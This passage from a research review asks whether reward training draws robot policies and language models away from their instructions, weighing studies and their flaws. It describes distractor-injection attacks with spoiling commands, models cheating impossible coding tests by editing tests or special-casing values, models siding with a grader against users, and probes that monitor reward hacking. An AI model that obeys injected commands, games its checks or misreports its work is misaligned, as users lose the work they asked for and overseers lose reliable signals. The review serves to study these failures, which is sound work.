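where p₀(c) is its frequency before training, M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over attempts that ended in c, and M is the same average over all attempts. Here r is the reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Both outcomes were well above average, so both grew.

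As a rough calculation, if every attempt in a group has that group's average score, the remaining failures score about 0.18 each. With β set to 0.5 for illustration, the calculated share of successes rises from 17 to 30 per cent and that of wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. In actual training, the shares rose to about 27 and 25 per cent.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and not a similar decoy. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube it was. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent when the decoy started in that position, and eliminated them when the red cube started there.

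These experiments are the best evidence that reward can create an attraction to the wrong object in a robot, because the two groups had the same starting policy, task and training method and differed only in the reward. But the written task went to Robometer, and the policy received no instruction. The wrong drawer was also still earning reward when the robot learned to open it. The result is therefore reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what its designers wanted, rather than an old reward disrupting a new task.

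One of Luo and colleagues' comparisons comes closer to testing the effect of an old reward. They took a policy previously trained on scores from learned reward models, including Robometer, and trained it further on the simulator's reward. Successes rose by 13.3 points, but wrong-drawer failures fell by only 1.6, again within the margin of error. An old attraction that resists retraining could explain this, but so could an ordinary mistake, since the policy that had never trained on those scores chose the wrong drawer almost as often to begin with, in a slightly different layout.

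Reward can also improve instruction-following. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained a robot policy to pick up a named object and put it in a container. The policy earned a reward of 0.1 for holding the correct object and 1 for placing it correctly. Training varied the objects, tables and positions. The rewarded policy did about as well as the best policy trained by imitation in familiar conditions and 42.6 per cent better with new objects and tables. It also did better when it had to choose between two objects. The rewarded policy practised by trial and error over a wider range of movements, so reward was not the only difference between the two training methods. Still, the result counts against any claim that reward inevitably weakens the influence of instructions.

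Liu and colleagues did not test whether objects that had earned reward in earlier episodes distracted the arm more than others. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) comes close. It trained policies on reward, and one evaluation placed four distractors in the scene, two from the training objects and two new. If the arm mistakenly grasped the training objects more often than the new ones, that would suggest an effect of past training, but the overall success rates combine both kinds.

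Robot policies of the kind that Zhang and colleagues studied now receive reward training too. *π_RL* (2025) describes a method that first trains π0 and π0.5 by imitation, then trains them on LIBERO with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Success on the standard LIBERO tasks is weak evidence that a policy follows its instructions, because in most of them it can infer the task from the scene alone. Researchers could give the same policy new instructions in familiar scenes before and after the reward stage, and count how often it does the familiar task instead. An increase would suggest that reward had strengthened the pull toward the familiar task, provided that the same amount of further imitation did not produce as large an increase.

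## Are language models drawn from their instructions to the kinds of problem they were trained on?

Language models come closer than robots to allowing the full test, because many learn from reward and nearly all take instructions. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains them on problems, mostly in mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check. If such a model has a reward-driven bias, it might start solving a mathematics problem it finds in a document when its instructions are to do something else with the document.

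Reasoning models stop following their instructions when someone inserts a problem into the prompt, in some tests almost every time. But the main study also inserted commands, and most of the effect seems to come from the models following them. The evidence that reward training made the models more distractible comes from one pair of small models and a table whose labels contradict the surrounding text.

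### A problem slipped into the prompt

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models on multiple-choice general knowledge, mathematics, following written constraints, calling software tools, and judging which of two answers is better. They then repeated the tests with extra text in the user's message. This text told the model to solve an unrelated problem and to follow a command meant to spoil the real answer, such as always choosing one particular option. They made sure that no response could satisfy both the inserted text and the original task.

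The unrelated problems were competition mathematics, competitive programming, logic puzzles, sequences of brackets to complete, and simple arithmetic with random numbers. For comparison, the researchers also inserted commands with no problem attached, using four standard forms and averaging the results.

Besides accuracy, they measured a distraction rate:

distraction rate = (1/N) Σ J(r_i)

Here N is the number of responses, r_i is the i-th response, and J(r_i) is 1 if another language model judges that response to be distracted and 0 if not. A response counts as distracted if it follows the inserted command or spends any tokens on the inserted problem. It does not count if it identifies the inserted text as a distraction and continues with the task. Zhang and colleagues calculated separate rates for the written reasoning and the final answer.

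The general-knowledge test, MMLU-Redux, has about 3,000 questions. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1 and for Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller model with 8 billion weights. The token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

| Inserted text | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 tokens | Qwen-3-8B accuracy | Qwen-3-8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 941 | 84.0% | 1,790 |
| Competition mathematics | under 1% | 4,928 | 3.5% | 3,090 |
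| Coding problem | under 1% | 4,739 | 12.8% | 4,023 |
| Simple arithmetic | under 1% | 1,649 | under 1% | 1,318 |
| Commands only | under 1% | 542 | 1.6% | 927 |

When the prompt contained a competition problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote five times as much and got almost every question wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell only from 99.0 to 88.2 per cent. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may resist inserted text better, so the comparisons between conditions matter more than the absolute figures.

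The distraction rate mostly rose as accuracy fell, but there were exceptions. When DeepSeek-R1 had to follow written constraints and the prompt also contained a coding problem, its accuracy dropped from 88.0 to 8.1 per cent, yet the judge classed none of its responses as distracted. On mathematics questions, the judge classed 40.5 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers as distracted by the competition problems, but the model's accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 95.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on a language model's classifications and that the field needs a more robust measure. A high distraction rate therefore does not establish the third condition for reward-driven attentional bias, that the distraction harms performance on the instructed task.

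### Drawn to the problem, or following an order?

On the knowledge questions, the commands hurt performance as much without a problem as with one. Simple arithmetic hurt performance at least as much as competition mathematics. Neither result is what one would expect if the models were drawn to the demanding problems that RLVR typically rewards.

The scores are also too low to be explained by distraction alone. The questions have four options each, so a model that was distracted by a mathematics problem and then guessed would still be right about a quarter of the time. To score under 1 per cent, a model has to avoid the right answer. The command inserted into the multiple-choice questions was to choose one fixed option that was almost always wrong, so a model that obeyed it would score close to zero.

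The models' written reasoning suggests the same. Zhang and colleagues had another language model sort the distracted responses into three groups. In "implicit" cases, which most resemble attentional capture in people, the reasoning moved to the inserted task without mentioning the conflict. In "overt" cases, the response openly acknowledged the inserted instruction. In "covert" cases, the reasoning showed awareness of the instruction but the final answer hid its influence. Overt and covert cases made up more than half of the distracted responses in five of the six models, and 81 per cent in DeepSeek-R1. This is only supporting evidence, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a model's answer.

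Accuracy also fell more the later the inserted text came in the prompt. The average drop was 48.7 per cent with the text at the start, 52.5 per cent in the middle and 60.4 per cent at the end. A model that gives extra weight to the latest instruction would behave this way whatever the instruction was about.

Obedience to the spoiling command does not explain everything, because on the tool-calling test the problems did much more damage than the commands alone:

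| Inserted text | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy | Qwen-3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 55.6% |
| Commands only | 46.2% | 55.4% |
| Simple arithmetic | 38.4% | 43.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 22.3% | 43.0% |
| Coding problem | 9.2% | 36.3% |

Here the kind of problem mattered, at least for DeepSeek-R1, although Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results as a whole that complexity is not the main factor. This is the best sign in the study that a problem's content can take processing away from the task. But the inserted text always asked the model to solve the problem. A model that obeyed would spend far longer on a coding problem than on a sum, and would have more chances to lose track of the tool call. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew from 347 to 3,994 tokens when the prompt contained a coding problem. No condition in the study included a problem without a request to solve it,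 so we can't tell whether the model was drawn to the problem or was following the request.

Language models will also obey text that contains neither a problem to solve nor a hostile command. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, asked models to translate, polish, reformat or extract information from a document. Each document contained three harmless leftovers from ordinary work that looked like instructions, such as an editor's note or a stray line about the output format. A model passed only if it did the task, kept the right format and ignored all three.

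When the Qwen3 models answered without written reasoning, the pass rate fell from about 66 per cent for the smallest (0.6 billion weights) to about 38 per cent for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues suggest that larger models search the document more for structure and so mistake notes for instructions. The gap in probability between a correct output and a distracted one also narrowed as models grew. Written reasoning lowered the pass rate in models of up to about 32 billion weights that use all their weights for every token, but raised it in three models that use only part of their weights at a time.

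### Does reward training make it worse?

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of reward by comparing two versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Both had learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers. One had then also gone through RLVR, so the pair isolates that last stage reasonably well. The paper prints these accuracies, in per cent:

| Inserted problem | Knowledge, "without RLVR" | Knowledge, "with RLVR" | Mathematics, "without RLVR" | Mathematics, "with RLVR" |
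|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.60 | 49.33 | 32.5 | 30.3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 9.66 | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.80 | 6.69 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Logic | 0.90 | 6.29 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Code | 2.92 | 5.14 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| Brackets | 4.69 | 16.96 | 18.8 | 19.5 |

According to the caption and the text, the RLVR model does better without distractors and worse with them. But under the printed column headings, it does slightly worse without distractors and better with every one of them. Either the headings are swapped or the conclusion is backwards.

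If the headings are right, RLVR made this model harder to distract, which would count against a reward-driven bias in this case. If the headings are swapped, RLVR made the model easier to distract, as Zhang and colleagues conclude.

The paper's text makes it more likely that the column headings were swapped. It describes the RLVR model as highly vulnerable to arithmetic and competition mathematics distractors on the knowledge questions. Those two distractors have the lowest scores in the column headed "without RLVR", at 0.68 and 0.80, while arithmetic has the second-highest of the five scores in the column headed "with RLVR". No corrected version seems to have appeared. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper on 17 October 2025, and in January 2026 its submission record showed no revision.

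Even with the headings swapped, the result is weak evidence for the bias. It compares only one pair of models. On mathematics, the gaps between them are 0.7 to 4.2 points on a test of 500 questions, and chance could explain most of them. The gaps on the knowledge questions are too large and consistent to be chance, but all ten scores are below the 25 per cent that guessing would give, so they mainly show which model followed the inserted command more often. If the RLVR stage also rewarded following written constraints, which a program can check as easily as arithmetic, an improvement in following commands would be unsurprising.

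Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that RLVR encourages a model to keep generating text, so it persists with irrelevant tasks as well as relevant ones. That would be a general habit, whereas value-driven capture in people is specific to the rewarded colour. The equivalent in a language model would be that a model rewarded for mathematics finds mathematics more distracting than other problems. The table doesn't settle this. If the headings are swapped, RLVR lowered scores on the knowledge questions by the most percentage points (12.3) when the inserted problem was a bracket sequence, but the largest proportional loss came with arithmetic.

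Engineers could answer this question by adapting the full test for robots. They would reward half the copies of a model for solving mathematics problems and the other half for solving logic puzzles, then tell every copy to translate documents. Each document would contain a mathematics problem, a logic puzzle or an ordinary paragraph of the same length, with no request to solve anything. A reward-driven bias would lead copies to solve the kind of problem they had been rewarded for solving instead of translating it.

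### Distractors that give no orders

Irrelevant text can harm reasoning models even when it contains no commands. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark NoisyBench from 11 existing tests of reasoning, question answering, tool use and alignment. They presented each question on its own, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

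All seven models scored worse with every kind of distractor. The drop in average score ranged from about 8 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents) to 81 per cent (a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with hard negatives). The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 9 per cent with random documents, 20 per cent with random chats and 38 per cent with hard negatives.

The largest drops are partly due to Lee and colleagues averaging the scores with a harmonic mean, which falls steeply when any one score approaches zero. The small DeepSeek model scored 10.2 per cent on one tool-use test with no distractor and 0.8 per cent with hard negatives, and this test accounts for much of its overall drop. With an ordinary average of the 11 scores, the 81 per cent drop becomes about 45 per cent, which is still large.

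In NoisyBench, a later release of DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.6 per cent on a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions without distractors, and about 76 per cent with each of the three kinds of distractor. In the earlier experiment, the original release fell from 89.2 per cent to under 1 per cent on general-knowledge questions when the inserted text included commands. The questions and model versions differ, but the second drop is so much larger that the commands probably explain most of the difference.

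A distractor's resemblance to the question made it harmful. As the similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning was not just a response to more text. The models appear to have used the extra tokens to check whether the similar passage was relevant. The simulated arms that Selder and colleagues trained also did worse when an unrewarded distractor looked like the target.

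Lee and colleagues also measured attention weights in a 4-billion-parameter model. They gave it simple arithmetic questions with an irrelevant sentence added, such as one about the probable weights of the animals it had to count. When the model answered wrongly, it gave the irrelevant sentence much more attention than when it answered correctly. A link between the two is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation in one small model. A confusing question could cause both the extra attention and the error. A passage can also attract a great deal of attention without changing what a model does, as the scrambled message did in Santana and Vico's experiment. A stronger test would reduce the attention to the irrelevant sentence and see whether the errors went away.

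### Distraction that needs no reward

Language models were easily distracted before RLVR became common. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) describes GSM-IC, a benchmark published by Shi and colleagues in 2023 that adds irrelevant information to arithmetic problems. The added information easily threw models off under a range of prompting methods.

One simple cause may be contextual entrainment, a language model's tendency to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in its prompt, whether or not the word is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found and named this effect in *Llama See, Llama Do*. In one example, they asked a model what colour mangoes are on the inside after giving it a sentence about bananas, a sentence about the capital of Canada, or the unrelated word "Promotion". In each case, a word from the added text became a more likely answer.

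The effect appeared in all five models tested. One of them, GPT-2 XL, learned only by predicting text, so the effect can't depend on reward. Distracting words typically started with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent, and the context could multiply this by 10 to 100. For the least likely words, even a hundredfold increase gives only about 0.1 per cent, which would rarely change an answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For instance, after "Japan is in Africa", "Africa" became a much more likely answer to a question about Greece.

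Niu and colleagues traced the effect to 3 to 10 per cent of the models' attention heads. When they set the output of these heads to zero, the effect shrank sharply and the models answered much as they would have without the context. General damage to the network would not normally restore the original answers, so these heads are probably responsible for much of the effect.

A strong habit can also override an instruction. The clearest demonstration uses the Stroop task, a psychological test in which people see colour words in mismatched ink, such as RED in blue, and have to name the ink colour. People read the words so automatically that it interferes with naming the colour. In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2026) showed language models pictures of such word lists and told them to name the colours.

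The models' accuracy fell sharply as the lists got longer. PNAS Nexus' press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives GPT-4o's accuracy on mismatched words as 91 per cent for lists of 5 words, 57 per cent for 10 and 15 per cent for 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held up until 20 words but was 24 per cent at 40. When lists mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. People's accuracy stays at around 95 per cent, according to TechRadar.

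The control conditions show that an irrelevant feature overrode the instruction. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that the models were almost perfect at naming the colours of strings of the letter X. They could therefore identify the colours and follow the instruction over a long list, and they failed only when the list contained words that competed with the colours. When they made errors, they read out the word instead of naming its colour.

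Patel told Dolan that the models, like people, have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours. Sha and Jiang's results from unpaid participants suggested the same explanation, practice, for colours. These models have also had reward training, and nobody has measured its contribution separately. But training to predict text is the obvious source of a habit of reading, and it involves no reward. The Stroop result meets the second and third conditions, which the robots that ignored a changed command nearly met, but it does not test the first or fourth.

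Patel also said that the models tend to solve the task perfectly when they write and run code. He regards this as avoiding the test, because the model uses a tool instead of suppressing a habit. For someone who only needs the right answer, the problem is smaller than the accuracy figures suggest if the model can run code.

### Do reasoning models lose sight of their instructions?

Reward training could also cause distraction less directly, by making a model reason at such length that it neglects its instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to follow simple constraints, such as a minimum number of words, with and without a request to reason step by step first. Nearly all of them followed fewer constraints when they reasoned. The largest fall was from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent, in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Reasoning helped with some constraints,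 such as producing a valid format, but it often led models to focus on the content and miss a word limit, or to add an explanation that broke a rule.

Li and colleagues also found that, while writing their answers, the models paid less attention to the words stating the constraints if they had reasoned first. Part of this drop could be arithmetic, because attention weights sum to one. If a constraint takes up 20 of the 200 tokens a model can read, an even spread gives it 10 per cent of the attention. After 1,800 tokens of reasoning, it would get 1 per cent, even if the model still weighted all tokens equally.

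These results concern reasoning at the time of use and provide little evidence about the effect of the training. The most relevant comparison in the study is between DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. V3 scored 85.2 per cent on the simple constraints and 71.2 per cent on more complex ones, while R1 scored 83.3 and 71.1 per cent. The differences are small, and Li and colleagues warn that such pairs may differ in other parts of their training. Reward training on reasoning problems does not seem to have greatly weakened R1's ability to follow instructions, at least when nothing else in the prompt competes with them.

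*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) examines the training more directly, by controlling the length of the written reasoning during reinforcement learning. Training that favoured longer reasoning could harm instruction-following. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning improved compliance but modestly reduced problem-solving accuracy. This improvement doesn't identify the cause of the harm. It suggests that the instruction had become distant or diluted, but repetition would also help a model that was drawn to something else, as in the two-item example, where a stronger instruction outweighs a learned preference.

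Other results go the opposite way. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites studies that found harm, but also work in which training models to write out thoughts before answering improved their general instruction-following. The same review mentions models that fail to perform badly on purpose when told to, apparently because of trained habits rather than a misunderstanding of the request. This case is narrow but informative, since most training discourages performing badly.

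*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports the finding closest to models being drawn from their instructions to a familiar kind of problem. It tested reasoning models on well-known puzzles with altered conditions. One change made a card-guessing problem simple, but the models overrode the new condition and reasoned about a more complicated standard version, for instance by assuming that there were two cards. The paper describes this as a tendency to prefer conventional reasoning to unusual instructions, rather than an inability to solve the problem.

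This resembles the robots that carried on with the familiar task when the instruction named a different object. Here, however, the altered question evoked the familiar puzzle by resembling it, and the prompt did not contain that puzzle as a separate distractor. A model could make the same mistake after simply reading the standard version many times. As with the robots, only a comparison with imitation training could show whether reward plays a part.

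## Do language models favour signs of reward and grading over the request itself?

In RLVR, a program checks each answer a language model gives. Anything in the input that reveals how the check works, such as a visible test or a stated scoring rule, can therefore be associated with reward, just as a kind of problem can. A model that has learned to use such cues may follow them instead of the request, which is a form of reward hacking.

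Recent language models often favour signs of reward and grading over the request when the two conflict, and reward training seems to make them more responsive to what they expect a grader to reward. But most of the evidence fits models that have switched to another way of scoring well, and little of it shows models trying to carry out the request while signs of reward divert some of their processing.

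### A keyword count

Suppose a prompt asks for a 100-word description of a hiking boot for a shop's website and adds that the grader will count how often the word "waterproof" appears. An ordinary description might use the word twice, but a reward hack would repeat it sixty times and tell the customer almost nothing about the boot.

If that count were also the training reward, the hack would score far higher than an ordinary description, so training would make the hack more common, as with the red item in the two-item example.

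*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a rubric for judging answers to prompts of this kind. Under this rubric, an answer is a hack if it exploits the stated measure in a way the requester clearly wouldn't want. An answer that does the task properly is not a hack, even if it also scores well or is only mediocre. For example, a description that uses "waterproof" five times because the boot's lining is its main selling point would not count as a hack.

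Keyword stuffing differs from attentional capture in people. In the 2011 experiment, the red circle slowed participants down while they were trying to find the odd shape. A model that writes "waterproof" sixty times may have processed the whole prompt well and used the scoring rule to decide what to write.

If a cue diverts processing, it should harm the requested work even when following the cue would gain the model nothing. If it only changes the model's strategy, the harm should appear only where the cue offers a way to score without doing the work. The second condition for reward-driven attentional bias may also not be met here, because a scoring rule that the user put in the prompt may be relevant to the request.

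### Tests that contradict the request

The conflict is sharper in programming, where the check is often a set of tests that the model can read. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing benchmarks so that no correct program could pass. For example, a model might be asked to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed to prioritise the written request over the tests, so any pass meant that the model had cheated.

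GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairing real software projects, after they were altered so that a single expected value was wrong. It passed 2.9 per cent of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems altered in the same way. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the tested value or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. On a version of the shorter problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under the loosest wording, which told it to pass all the tests, and 1 per cent under the strictest, which told it to stop and report any flawed test. Some of the cheating was therefore the model following instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when Zhong and colleagues removed the instruction to pass all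 the tests.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, as expected, since a model can't write a special case for a test it can't see. It also lowered success on the original, solvable tasks, so visible tests help a model do what the user wants when the tests match the request. If tests only drew processing away from the request, hiding them should have raised success on the solvable tasks.

### Does reward training strengthen the pull of the grader?

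*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model would side with its grader against its users or developers by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. The researchers trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards one behaviour and a company leadership that prefers the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. They used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

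Their main measure compares how often the two copies show the behaviour:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

R₁ is the rate in the copy whose documents described the grader as favouring the behaviour, and R₂ is the rate in the copy whose documents described the grader as opposing it. A positive gap means that the behaviour is more common when the grader is described as favouring it. The logit keeps the measure sensitive near 0 and 100 per cent, where differences in the plain rate are small.

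One test used checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

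The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests of trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the conflict in the documents was between users and company leadership, with no grader involved, the balance changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints were not just more suggestible in general.

This is the best evidence in language models for the first condition, that priority comes from reward. But there was no matching copy given the same amount of further training without reward, and later checkpoints are also more capable in other ways. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

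The behaviour looks like a change of strategy rather than a failure to notice the request. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model acknowledged the request in its written reasoning and then set it aside.

### Scores and success inside the network

Attention heads respond to signs of reward in a prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-32B 100 creative writing tasks. Each prompt contained five earlier attempts, each randomly labelled with a score of 1 or 10. They measured how much each of 2,048 heads attended to each attempt, subtracted the attention it received when every score was 1, and correlated the difference with the score.

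Of these heads, 249 attended more to high-scoring attempts and 348 attended more to low-scoring ones. About 102 would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Because the labels were random, the heads must have been responding to the scores and not to the quality of the writing. But many of these responses may be weak, because with 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough to pass, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in attention.

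The scores appeared in the prompt, so the result does not show which features earned reward in training. Attending to the scores probably also helped with the task, since models in related experiments by Song and colleagues improved less over repeated attempts when every score was zero.

In a second study, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, on the activations in one layer of a model. The probe predicted "value", the probability that the model will reach the right answer from its current point. The researchers then removed the probe's inputs in groups, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The predictions remained accurate with fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs, and the researchers called these remaining inputs value neurons.

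They used the same method to find "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. These carry information about how each paragraph of reasoning changes the value:

δ = γ × (value after the paragraph) − (value before it)

With a discount factor γ of 1, a paragraph that raises the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.8 gives δ = +0.5, and a mistake that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 gives δ = −0.6. The researchers estimated the chance at each point by letting the model finish its answer several times from there. In two examples, one such neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical error.

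Xu and colleagues also tested whether value neurons matter for performance by setting the top 1 per cent in a single layer to zero in a model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers tested one at a time. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. They compared different kinds of task in only one layer, where scores on three reasoning tests fell by 16 to 40 points and scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

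The fall in accuracy may partly reflect general damage, a known risk of setting activations to zero. Zeroing neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method unrelated to value, also lowered accuracy, to 48.2 per cent in one layer. Small errors also have more chances to build up in a long chain of reasoning than in a short factual answer. The researchers call these tests preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations.

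Even if the interpretation is right and value neurons track how well the requested task is likely to go, they are not evidence that the model is distracted from that task. They also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which came out before RLVR became a standard part of training, so they probably don't depend on RLVR.

Anthropic's findings on its own models, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues, bear more directly on the effect of training reward. In Claude Fable 5, internal signals that separated more hackable from less hackable training environments grew stronger during training. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned. The model was therefore using information about grading, but these findings do not show whether this made it do the requested work worse.

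### Signals that accompany hacking

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked internal signals in two small models as they learned to reward hack. They rewarded the models for writing programs that passed tests on LeetCode problems. They also allowed the models to rewrite the function that ran the tests, but did not suggest it.

At first the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. They went back to trying to solve the problems, seldom succeeded, and after about 25 training steps returned to hacking, this time replacing the checks with statements that could not fail. When the problems were easier, the larger model kept solving them honestly. This fits a choice between strategies, in which hacking spreads when it earns more reward than solving the problems.

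To find out what accompanied the hacking, the researchers built a direction in the network's activations for each of three concepts: shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept and were unrelated to programming. In one shortcut pair, success was measured by the number of support tickets closed. The first sentence described a plan to close tickets without fixing anything, and the second described a plan to fix the problems.

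The direction is the average difference between the activations for the two sentences over 60 of the pairs:

d = (1/60) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ comes from the sentence that expresses the concept and h⁻ from its partner. The score of any later activation h is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the matching value in d. If d were (2, −1), an activation of (3, 1) would score 5 and one of (1, 2) would score 0. All three directions ranked the other 20 pairs correctly.

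The shortcut score stayed level when the models could not edit the tests and rose with the hacking rate when they could. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt, was 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs of 51 to 57 per cent. The deception score rose only a little, and the evaluation awareness score rose moderately in one model and hardly at all in the other.

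Both sentences in each published shortcut pair mention the measure of success, so the shortcut direction captures a plan to game the measure rather than just awareness of it. The evaluation-awareness direction is the closest to noticing a grader, and it tracked hacking poorly. This favours strategy over attention as the explanation for hacking, though the models were small and a few dozen sentences may not capture the relevant kind of awareness.

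Wu and Tang are also unclear about where the scores came from. They refer in one place to the activations of each attempt and in another to the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every attempt at a problem. Only scores taken from the attempts themselves could distinguish a hack from an honest attempt at the same problem. They then used the score as a penalty during training, which reduced hacking.

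Their most relevant result for the third condition, a cost to the instructed task, comes from testing the trained models on programming problems whose tests they could no longer edit:

| Model | Could edit tests in training | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
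| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |

The models that had learned to hack solved fewer problems even when hacking could gain them nothing. The drop was largest on LeetCode problems, the kind on which they had learned to hack. This resembles a bias that persists after its reward is gone. But these models had also earned little reward for real solutions, so part of the gap may come from lack of practice. They may also have kept the habit of writing throwaway programs, which fail when the tests are genuine. Either explanation could hold without the test function having drawn processing away from the problem.

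A detector can also pick up signs of reward hacking while a model is writing. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the two versions apart.

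The detector gives every token a probability of hacking, averages these over the tokens and the last four layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues compared its flags with labels from GPT-4o using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that were hacks with the share of hacks it flagged and has a maximum of 1. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for models trained partly on hacking examples, in proportions the detector had never seen, and from 0.78 to 0.96 for models trained only on hacking examples.

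These figures measure agreement with another language model, whose labels may be wrong. The classifier also learned to recognise which version of a model produced the activations, so it may partly detect how the model was trained rather than whether a particular answer contains a hack. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one benchmark and a few small models.

The signal faded during the reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen. Longer reasoning strengthened it in some models trained with 5 or 10 per cent hacking examples, but not in those trained with none. The detector can show that a model is in a state associated with hacking, but not how much processing shifts from the request to the scoring rule.

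### Do promised rewards change effort?

A prompt can also promise a reward for good work. If signs of reward had a general pull on language models, such promises should make the work better or worse. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Rankings of the outcomes based on these choices predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

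The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Other language models compared the pieces without seeing the promise.

Pieces written for a high-ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). Quality could still change, since pieces written under an instruction to try harder won 76.8 per cent of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. Pieces written for a harmful outcome won only 40.5 per cent of the time against pieces with no stated outcome, apparently because the models held back.

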